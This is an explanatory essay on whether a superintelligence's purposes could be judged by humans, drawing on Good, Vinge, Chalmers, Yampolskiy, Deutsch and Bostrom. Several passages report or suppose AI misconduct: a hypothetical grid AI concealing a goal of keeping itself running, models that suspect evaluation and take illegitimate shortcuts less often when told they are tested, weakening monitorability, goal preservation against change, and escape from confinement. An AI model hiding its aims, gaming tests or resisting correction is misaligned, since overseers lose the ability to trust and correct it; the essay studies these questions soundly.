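# Is the Singularity a Good or Bad Prospect If Humans Cannot Judge Its Purposes, and Does It Matter If There Is No Alternative?

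## What is the question, and where did it come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, after which people can no longer foresee or steer what happens. Those who expect it usually think it will produce a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Much of the argument about such a mind concerns whether people could control it and whether they would survive it. A less familiar argument concerns its purposes, meaning what it would pursue for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Humans might be unable to judge those purposes because they were hidden, too complicated to follow, or beyond anything humans know about morality. It is then hard to say what it would mean to call the superintelligence's arrival good or bad. If nobody can prevent its arrival, it is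 also hard to say why the answer would matter.

The worry that machines could outthink people is older than the term "singularity." In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, warned that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the passage, in which Turing adds that even if people kept the power to switch the machines off, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." Turing was concerned there with human standing, and he did not discuss what purposes the machines might have once they surpassed people.

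### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during World War II, raised the question briefly in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought that whether this ended in utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings."

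Six years later he gave the argument the form people still discuss. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could. If humans designed the first one, it could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

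People often leave out that last condition when they quote the passage. It is an odd condition, because humans would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would already have to be somewhat docile. Despite the risk, Good wrote in the same paper that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In all of these remarks he judges the outcome by what it does for people, and he shows no doubt that this is the right measure.

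The philosopher David Chalmers later took the argument apart to see which pieces a critic could deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then needs three premises:

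1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Good's reasoning supports the third premise. All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater, for Chalmers, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing, or close enough to one that we can compare it across systems. Chalmers grants that someone might reject this assumption.

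Besides being more intelligent, each machine could also be faster than the last. Suppose a machine takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same in the same amount of its own working time. The next generation arrives after one more year, the one after that in six months, and the total for infinitely many generations is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Physics rules out an infinite sequence, as Chalmers says, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits on speed or intelligence, so the process could continue for a long way before it stalled. He keeps the word "singularity" for an explosion of Good's kind, with or without the speed-up. A looser use covers any technological change so fast that nobody can predict its consequences. The definition at the head of this section combines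 the two, because the puzzle about purposes depends on both a mind far above the human level and people who cannot predict where it is going.

### Vinge and the frame of good and evil

The puzzle comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences." Vinge thought the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

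Vinge makes three claims that outline the later debate. The first is that nobody can see past the singularity, which he supports with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while humans solve many of them thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals. The main difficulty, though, is a difference in kind rather than speed. Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly" superhuman, and one that differs in kind from a human mind "strongly" superhuman. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to a single human insight. A person with enough time and patience might understand the purposes of a weakly superhuman mind, but could not count on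 understanding those of a strongly superhuman one.

Vinge next claims that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He allows that it may not happen, because machine minds may turn out to be impossible or hardware may level off too early. Otherwise, he thinks competition makes it inevitable. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He expects the work to continue even if every government is in deadly fear of the result. He also has little faith in safeguards, because he thinks a mind that runs a million times faster than the people confining it will find a way out. Rules strict enough to restrain it would also make it less able, which would give the advantage to whoever builds an unrestrained version. Later writers have added other arguments for inevitability,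 but the one from competition remains central.

The third and strangest claim is that even if everything goes well, the new era is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only thin channels between them. Vinge supposes that humans become their own successors, that those who prefer to stay as they are receive kind treatment, and that nobody has to die. But a mind of fixed capacity cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop more than a person. It has to grow, and Vinge wonders what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have with the one it started as. Such minds would also exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and could copy pieces of themselves and merge them with others. In one sense this is the very old dream of truly knowing one another and having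 unlimited time, but Vinge admits that it also looks a lot like his worst case, in which minds of human level survive as components in something larger.

He does not say why the frame needs such minds, but the reason is easy to infer. Ordinary moral talk requires someone who did the deed and someone who suffered it, and both must remain the same people long enough for blame, debt or apology to make sense. If two minds merge and the result later splits into three, it is unclear which of the three must keep a promise made by one of the originals, or whether anybody has died.

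The prospect of minds that merge and divide is a good reason to expect trouble for promises, rights and guilt, but a much weaker reason to give up on good and bad altogether. Misery in such a mind is still misery, and someone who thinks misery is bad wherever it occurs can say so without counting the minds. Vinge does not give up on good and bad either. He expects "certain notions of ethics" to survive, suggests that the bandwidth of a connection might one day distinguish self from others, and earlier in the essay calls the possible outcomes "pretty bad" without any sign that he thinks the words have lost their meaning.

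People easily confuse Vinge's claim with the claim that humans cannot know whether the future would be good. That second claim assumes an answer exists. If Vinge is literally right, the old terms no longer apply, and there may be no such answer.

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he conceded that "we are the initiators". Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, he wrote, and people are free to set the initial conditions so that events turn out less hostile to them than they otherwise might. He was not confident about how. He had hoped that enhancing human minds would prove safer than building artificial ones, but came to fear a sinister elite of enhanced people with millions of years of competitive instinct behind them. He thought a creature built from scratch might be gentler. But anyone choosing between initial conditions needs some way of ranking the outcomes,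 and so needs some of the vocabulary that Vinge had just called unfit for the purpose.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of value

Vinge's future is hard to rate for two reasons that he never quite separates. Nobody knows what it will contain, and nobody knows how to value some of the things it might contain. Chalmers distinguishes uncertainty about facts, such as whether humans would survive at all, from uncertainty about values. Better forecasting reduces uncertainty about facts but may not reduce uncertainty about values, because two people could have the same complete history of the next thousand years and still disagree about whether those years were good. Whether greater intelligence would itself bring better values is a separate question, on which Chalmers contrasts Kant with Hume.

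Chalmers also distinguishes two kinds of value the outcome could have. Its agent-relative value is how good it is for a particular person or group and those they care about. Its agent-neutral value is how good it is from no one's point of view in particular. For example, if a stranger gets a job that someone's daughter wanted, and the stranger would do it better, the result is worse for the family but may be better overall. Chalmers's example is the replacement of humans by machines, which might be bad in the agent-relative sense, since it is bad for humans, but good in the agent-neutral sense. The claim that it is good in the agent-neutral sense needs an extra premise, such as that lives are worth more the more intelligent and complex they are, and many people would reject that premise. But the example only has to be possible to show that "Would the singularity be good?" is an incomplete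 question until someone says good for whom, or good by which measure.

The division also matters because humans' inability to judge the machine's purposes makes the agent-neutral verdict much more uncertain than the agent-relative one. People have a fair idea of what would be bad for them. They can say that extinction or life as livestock would be bad without understanding why a superintelligence caused it, so the agent-relative verdict depends more on how the machine treats people than on its ultimate purposes. But if the machines replace humans and then spend a million years on something no human can follow, the agent-neutral value of that outcome depends largely on whether the activity was worth doing, which humans cannot tell.

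### Three positions that can go together

People have taken three positions on this question. Some think the future beyond the singularity may be good, even if its purposes are not human ones. Others think humans cannot know whether it would be good. A third group thinks the question does not matter because there is no alternative.

One person can hold all of these views at once, though they sound like rivals. Suppose a ship cannot turn round and is bound for a coast that none of its passengers has seen. The country may be pleasant, no passenger can find out before landing, and a passenger might reasonably say that there is no use in asking, since the ship is going there anyway. These remarks are consistent because they are about different things: what the country is like, what the passengers can know about it, and what they could do with that knowledge.

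However, combining these positions weakens the hopeful one. If humans cannot know, then saying the future may be good means only that nothing rules out a good future, and nothing rules out a terrible one either. Anyone who wants comfort from that "may" needs a reason to think the good outcome is likely, and needs to explain how humans could have that reason if they are so ignorant. Calling the question moot doesn't help, because the fact that something is coming is not evidence about whether it is good.

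Calling the question moot also confuses an evaluative question, whether something is good or bad, with a practical one, what anyone should do about it. An earthquake that nobody can prevent is still bad. And people sometimes have to act before the evaluative question is settled, just as a doctor may have to treat a patient before anyone knows what the illness is. If the singularity is inevitable, that affects only part of the practical question, because Vinge thinks people can still set the initial conditions. Chalmers thinks they may be able to do more, since his defeaters include the possibility that humans or their successors decide a singularity would be bad and prevent the research that leads to it. In that case, their judgment helps determine whether the singularity happens. Vinge would reply that some competitor will always ignore that judgment. This disagreement is about politics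 and economics, so moral philosophy won't resolve it.

For a long time the practical question was not urgent. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2010 Chalmers said that even human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. The prospect now looks much less remote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when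 models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. On November 10 the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that this means two years' worth of progress in one, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", and such a forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The acceleration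 METR measured is still some way short of Good's explosion, in which machines design their successors without help, and Anthropic says that its newest released model does not seem close to replacing its research staff.

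## In what sense could a superintelligence's purposes be beyond human judgement?

Humans might be unable to judge a superintelligence's purposes because the purposes are hidden, because they are built on concepts that human minds cannot form, or because humans understand them but do not know enough about morality to evaluate them. Writers on the singularity tend not to distinguish these three cases, even though a remedy for one does little for the others.

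First, a superintelligence could put its purposes beyond human judgement by hiding them. Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid, and its only ultimate goal is to keep operating. It tells the engineers that it wants to keep the lights on, and it does keep them on, because that is the best way to avoid being replaced. An engineer who learned of its real purpose would understand it at once and have a firm opinion about it. The engineer lacks only information, and the remedy is to get it, either by making the system honest or by finding a way to detect its purpose without relying on what it says.

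Nobody can give a direct example of a purpose that humans have no concepts for, but the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer offers an analogy. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow put humans to work for them. In one story, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies in order to spear them. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm. In another story, a council of humans has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at accelerated speed. Conitzer is not sure it is even meaningful to ask what ants would want in that case. He is writing mainly about options that the weaker mind could never think of, but the same difficulty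 applies to purposes. Honesty would not solve it, because the ants would not understand even if the humans told them everything. They would need different minds, or an interpreter who somehow knew what they would think if they could understand.

A superintelligence could have a purpose that people understand but cannot evaluate. For example, it might truthfully tell us that it could bring about ten billion people with excellent lives, but prefers a hundred trillion people whose lives are only just worth living, because the total amount of happiness would be greater. Anyone can understand this preference, but philosophers still disagree about whether it is right, a problem the philosopher Derek Parfit posed in 1984. To judge it, people would need more moral knowledge, rather than further disclosure or a better grasp of the concepts. They would have to work out that knowledge themselves or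 accept it from a wiser judge.

In practice, it may be hard to tell which of these situations one is in. An honest superintelligence might say "You would not understand" about a purpose beyond human concepts, but a dishonest one might say the same to hide a purpose that everybody would understand and reject. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that an advanced system could fit believable lies to the mental capacity of the person it was talking to. So people would have to rule out that the system was hiding its purpose before they had much reason to believe that the purpose was beyond them.

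### Models that suspect a test

Ruling it out is already difficult with existing systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Developers often rely on monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that review a system's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch bad behaviour are weakening. In the technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One difficulty is that models consider whether they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96%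 of cases in one pre-release evaluation.

A test reveals a model's purposes only if the model would act the same way outside the test. This is harder to assume about a model that constantly checks whether it is being tested. Such a model isn't necessarily hiding something, since it may behave as usual anyway, just as a shop assistant may when they suspect that a customer is an inspector.

Anthropic's own measure is stricter, counting only cases where the model's internal states suggest both that it is treating the situation as a test and that this affects a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little to no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changes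 behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the start said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It also measured cheating, which a model can do without having any secret ultimate purpose. But anyone who inferred Fable 5.2's aims from the runs with the added line would have judged them too favourably.

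Still, hiding is the most tractable of the three problems, because the system has a purpose that humans would recognise and might find with better instruments.

### Could an explanation be too much for any human?

Whether there are purposes that no human could ever grasp is a more philosophical dispute. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would at least make decisions that no human could grasp. He requires an explanation to be completely accurate, and argues that it cannot then also be comprehensible. His example is a mortgage system that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant, though modern systems can weigh billions of factors. The system could report all hundred facts with their weights, which would tell the applicant almost nothing, or it could mention only the two most important. The shorter explanation would omit 98 facts that also counted, and a system that used only the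 top two might have decided differently.

He supports this with a counting argument from the theory of data compression. A decision, with everything that went into it, can be written as a string of ones and zeros. There are eight strings of three digits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same short version. The same holds at any length, so some decisions have no exact account shorter than the full record. Yampolskiy similarly argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and cannot hold a complete model of possible minds that have vastly more.

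Yampolskiy's arguments apply better to a superintelligence's decisions than to its purposes. A chess computer may examine many millions of positions before it moves, and nobody could read the full record, but its purpose is to win. People can also learn that a neighbour wants a quiet street without a complete account of the neighbour's brain. A superintelligence could likewise have a purpose that can be stated briefly, even if no one can follow its plans. The arguments apply to its purpose only if that purpose is itself long and irregular. It might be, since nobody has managed to write down what humans value in a short rule. In that case an approximate account could be dangerous, because it might leave out the part that made the purpose good or terrible.

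In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot grasp that property. Minds are biological products, and different kinds have different limits. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be able to grasp everything. His own example of something closed to humans is whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. He also insists that something can be real even though a given mind is closed to it. If he is right, a superintelligence could have a purpose that was real, and perhaps good, but that no human could think about, however much time they had.

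David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks there are no such limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are "universal explainers". The idea comes from computing, where a machine that can perform a few basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks humans passed a similar threshold in their ability to create explanations, and can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. A superintelligence would think faster and remember more, but he thinks people can build machines to make up the difference. He regards the claim that humans can never understand part of the world as little better than an appeal to the supernatural. He would not accept the comparison with ants as an objection, because ants do not create explanations.

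Deutsch allows an exception. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him about the 21 to 24% of Americans in the lowest band of a literacy survey, who cannot do things like total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that some people have very severe brain damage, and that at some point such a person would need augmented hardware and software to do the task. So a mind is universal only if its equipment is good enough, and it is fair to ask whether ordinary human equipment is good enough for everything a superintelligence might want to explain.

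Chess offers a test of this. Yampolskiy's model of an ideal explanation is a machine that justifies giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Suppose the opponent has five legal replies at each turn. The opponent replies 11 times before the end, so a person checking the claim would have to go through 5¹¹ lines of play, or about 49 million. At ten seconds a line, without sleep, that takes about 15 years. If the machine announced mate in 20, there would be 5¹⁹ lines, and checking them would take about six million years. A beginner has every concept needed for every step, so the explanation is within human reach in Deutsch's sense, but no human would ever finish it. Yampolskiy accepts that people might follow such explanations "given infinite time", but argues that they can't in practice.

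Deutsch would object that a list of lines is a poor explanation. A good teacher would point out that the king is stuck behind its own pawns, and that one remark might replace millions of lines. Much of science consists of such remarks. This is a strong reply, but the counting argument limits it, because some things have no shorter version, and a superintelligence's purposes may be among them. Deutsch could also suggest giving the 49 million lines to a computer. That would show that the sacrifice works, but the person would still not see why.

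Whether understanding a purpose would take six million years or is impossible makes little difference to someone who has to judge it soon. The dispute matters more for deciding what people should do. If Deutsch is right, slower development, better tools and patient teaching would all bring the purpose closer to human judgement, whereas if McGinn is right, only a different kind of mind would.

### Betting on the master

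Perhaps people could judge a superintelligence by the outcome it will bring about, without understanding its decisions. A weak chess player cannot predict a master's moves but can predict that the master will win. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders knew that it would try to win, but not what it would play on any given turn. He also gives a short proof that people cannot accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. This proof still leaves open the possibility of predicting the result.

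But the weak player's bet was safe only because a master who wants to win usually will. Suppose the master may instead be playing losing chess, a variant in which the aim is to get rid of all one's pieces, or may be letting a child win. If the master puts the queen where a pawn can take it, a weak spectator cannot tell from the move whether it is the start of a brilliant attack, a step towards losing on purpose, or a kindness. Unless the spectator knows the aim, the master's skill doesn't help predict the result, because the master can bring about whichever result he or she prefers. Yampolskiy notes that with real systems the overall goal may be unknown, or known only in terms as loose as "make the world better".

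People might still be able to predict some of what a superintelligence would do. Yampolskiy quotes contributors to Arbital, an online reference site with many articles on AI, who imagine that people find a giant alien machine. From its pipes and superconducting cables, they might work out that it was distributing energy very efficiently, but have no idea what the energy was for. In the same way, people might predict that a superintelligence will gather energy and materials, because those are useful for almost anything. This prediction is relevant to the agent-relative question, since humans need energy and materials too. But it is almost no help in judging whether the purpose is worthwhile, because a mind that wanted to cure every disease and a mind that wanted to spread misery might both begin by building power stations.

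### Checking what one could not have found

A more promising idea is that people can often check an answer they could never have produced. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, which send each point of a space to another point. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge's three-dimensional map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so no map can undo it.

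Anyone who can differentiate and multiply out brackets can confirm both facts. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. Tao counts 1,299 equations that must all hold at once, against 120 degrees of freedom for a typical polynomial of the same degree, and thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to succeed. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Verifications in Lean, another such program, appeared the same day.

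Mathematicians knew that the counterexample was right before they knew why. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation with its answer. They can explain which terms appear in the map, but not their coefficients. Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying simple polynomials. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and one quadratic, which is where the three points come from. He still has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for one step. Deutsch could fairly add that mathematicians understood most of the reason by the following day.

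Nobody knows how to build a proof checker like Isabelle for purposes, though it would be very useful. Proof checkers work because mathematicians already agree on what a statement means and on what follows from what. Suppose a superintelligence proposes to fill the galaxy with minds engaged in some kind of contemplation. Before a program could check whether this is good, someone would have to supply the standard. One person would tell it to count pleasure and suffering, and another to look for violations of rights. The two programs could give opposite answers even if both worked correctly. Engineers who lack a proof can build a bridge and see whether it stands, but after trying out a purpose, someone would still have to judge whether the result was good, which was the original question.

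People can partly check a superintelligence's purposes. They can look for false factual claims behind a purpose or for demands that cannot both be met, and they can recognise plain cruelty. These checks work well for rejecting purposes but much less well for approving them, because a well-informed and perfectly consistent mind could still want something that is dreadful in a way that humans fail to notice.

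Some evidence suggests that people can recognise when a moral view is better than the one they started with. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in answering, and turned their replies into short descriptions of values. It then wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. By "wiser" the researchers meant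 that the person would no longer need the old value in that situation, because the new one made clear what had really mattered or balanced the old one against other concerns.

The resulting network had 85 values and 100 links, each recording a majority judgement that one value was wiser than another in a given context. The links formed only one small circle, in which the judgements led back to where they began. At the end, the researchers showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their own was in a fair position. The researchers also identified 60 conversations in which the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as the researchers included more people's judgements, which suggests that people without that experience could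 still recognise what those with it had learned.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that the method could scale to superintelligence, with the system adding new values and links and humans double-checking them. The study gives only modest support for this. Calling a position fair is weaker than seeing for oneself that another value is wiser, and a majority can agree on something false. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. A superintelligence would presumably write far more convincing stories than GPT-4. One test would be to have the model write equally persuasive stories for the opposite changes and see how many people agreed with those.

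Another difficulty is that the participants compared values that other Americans already held, a step or so from their own, while the values of a mind far above the human level might be many steps away. If people judged each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, they would have about an 8% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right. After the first few steps, they would also be comparing two values that no human had ever lived by. The researchers acknowledge that their method may do poorly in contexts "where no humans have become wise", and a superintelligence's purposes could easily fall into such a context.

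## Would a more intelligent being have better purposes?

Even if people could never evaluate a superintelligence's purposes for themselves, they might hope that a mind so far ahead of them in physics and mathematics would be ahead of them in ethics too. It would then have better purposes than theirs, and nobody would need to check. This sounds like a single thought, but it combines four claims:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
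2. A sufficiently intelligent being would find them.
3. A being that found them would be moved to act on them.
4. It would be good for humans if it did.

The hope can fail at any of these points. There may be no moral truths, in which case more intelligence only makes a being better at getting what it already wants. Or there may be moral truths that intelligence alone cannot reach. Perhaps nobody can see that pain is bad without having felt it, in which case a mind that had never felt anything could know all of physics and still not know that pain is bad. A being might also know what is right and not do it, like someone who is convinced that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway. And a being might find the moral truths, follow them faithfully, and conclude that it should use the Earth for something other than housing people.

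Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the combination of moral truth, discovery and motivation the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He notes that philosophers dispute every part of it. Adding the claim about humans makes the combination less likely. Someone who gives each of the four claims a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance.

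Whether the moral truths favour humans matters mainly to the agent-relative verdict. If a superintelligence found those truths and followed them, the agent-neutral value of the outcome could be high even if people fared badly. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill or luck. If it fails, a superintelligence might still have good purposes, but only because its makers managed to give it some or were lucky.

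### Kant, Hume and a morality explosion

The underlying disagreement goes back to the eighteenth century, when David Hume argued that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. Someone who learns that a mushroom is poisonous stops wanting to eat it, but only because they already wanted to stay alive. If Hume was right, a being could know everything and still have almost any purpose.

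Immanuel Kant thought that reason rules out some ways of acting. One of his examples is a person who borrows money with a false promise to repay it. This works only because people generally trust promises, and they would stop trusting them if everyone made false ones. So the borrower relies on a rule while making an exception for themselves. Kant considered this a failure of reason, and he thought a fully rational being would be fully moral.

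Chalmers notes that if more intelligence brings more rationality, and more rationality brings more morality, then an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". But he cautions that greater intelligence may not bring greater rationality, and that Kant may have had in mind a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a highly intelligent machine could lack. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain. He adds that if Kant is right, people will find it harder to constrain the values of later systems, because each generation might reject its predecessor's values as irrational.

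History gives the Kantian side some support. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, mentions the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people have gradually extended their moral concern from family and tribe to other nations and races. If reasoning drove that change, better reasoners might extend their concern further. But all the reasoners so far have been human, and nearly all of them began by caring about somebody. By reasoning, they may have realized that strangers resemble the people they already loved. It is much less clear how the same reasoning would affect a mind that started out caring about no one.

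### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the Humean side its standard modern form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends the orthogonality thesis. This says that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal", or purpose. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position along one axis doesn't determine its position along the other. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

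The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complicated goals. An agent may need some processing power, and perhaps some intelligence, for its goals to guide its decisions. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

How Bostrom defines intelligence matters more. He means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach goals, and he deliberately leaves out anything richer that philosophers might call reason. His example is Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks that is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

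So the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that it contained nothing much like beliefs and desires. Bostrom similarly argues that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a superintelligence might lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully.

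The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. It also does not imply that a superintelligence would probably have a strange or terrible goal. A doctor could know everything about medicine and want to kill patients, but a patient can infer very little from that possibility about how many such doctors there are. The thesis therefore contradicts the view that a superintelligence must be good, but someone who thinks only that it would probably be good can accept the thesis.

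Bostrom answers the more modest optimist with a reason to think that a bad goal would last. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. Häggström gives an example. Suppose a paperclip-making superintelligence wonders whether it ought to protect ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs some measure of which goal is better, and its only measure is how many paperclips would result. In most situations, keeping its present goal would lead to more of them.

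There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a stronger machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker works out that agreeing means more paperclips, and changes its goal. Because of such cases, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, divide the thesis into a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, and the weak version is that for nearly any such pair there is some environment where they are compatible. The captured machine is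 a counterexample only to the strong version. Its change of goal isn't moral progress either, since it acted under threat and would have adopted a worse goal on the same terms. Bostrom mentions a more encouraging exception, an agent that already wants to become one motivated by compassion, but somebody would first have had to give it that wish.

### Must a mind reason about its goals in order to have them?

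In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that Bostrom is wrong to assume that a machine starts with a definite goal. He considers what it would take to tell a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone would have to say whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold any paper, or clips in a simulated world. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance but never all of them, so a machine with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal is.

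A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can easily learn that mining ore is worthwhile, because ore leads to more paperclips. It is harder to see how it could learn an ultimate goal. If it corrects the goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and responds that people seem to learn ultimate goals anyway. In Dickens's story, for example, Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and company to money, and readers think he has learned something. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning how well a mind's goals and beliefs fit together when all of them are open to revision. Coherence is definite enough to rule out some goals, but in Petersen's view it is too formal to count as a goal itself.

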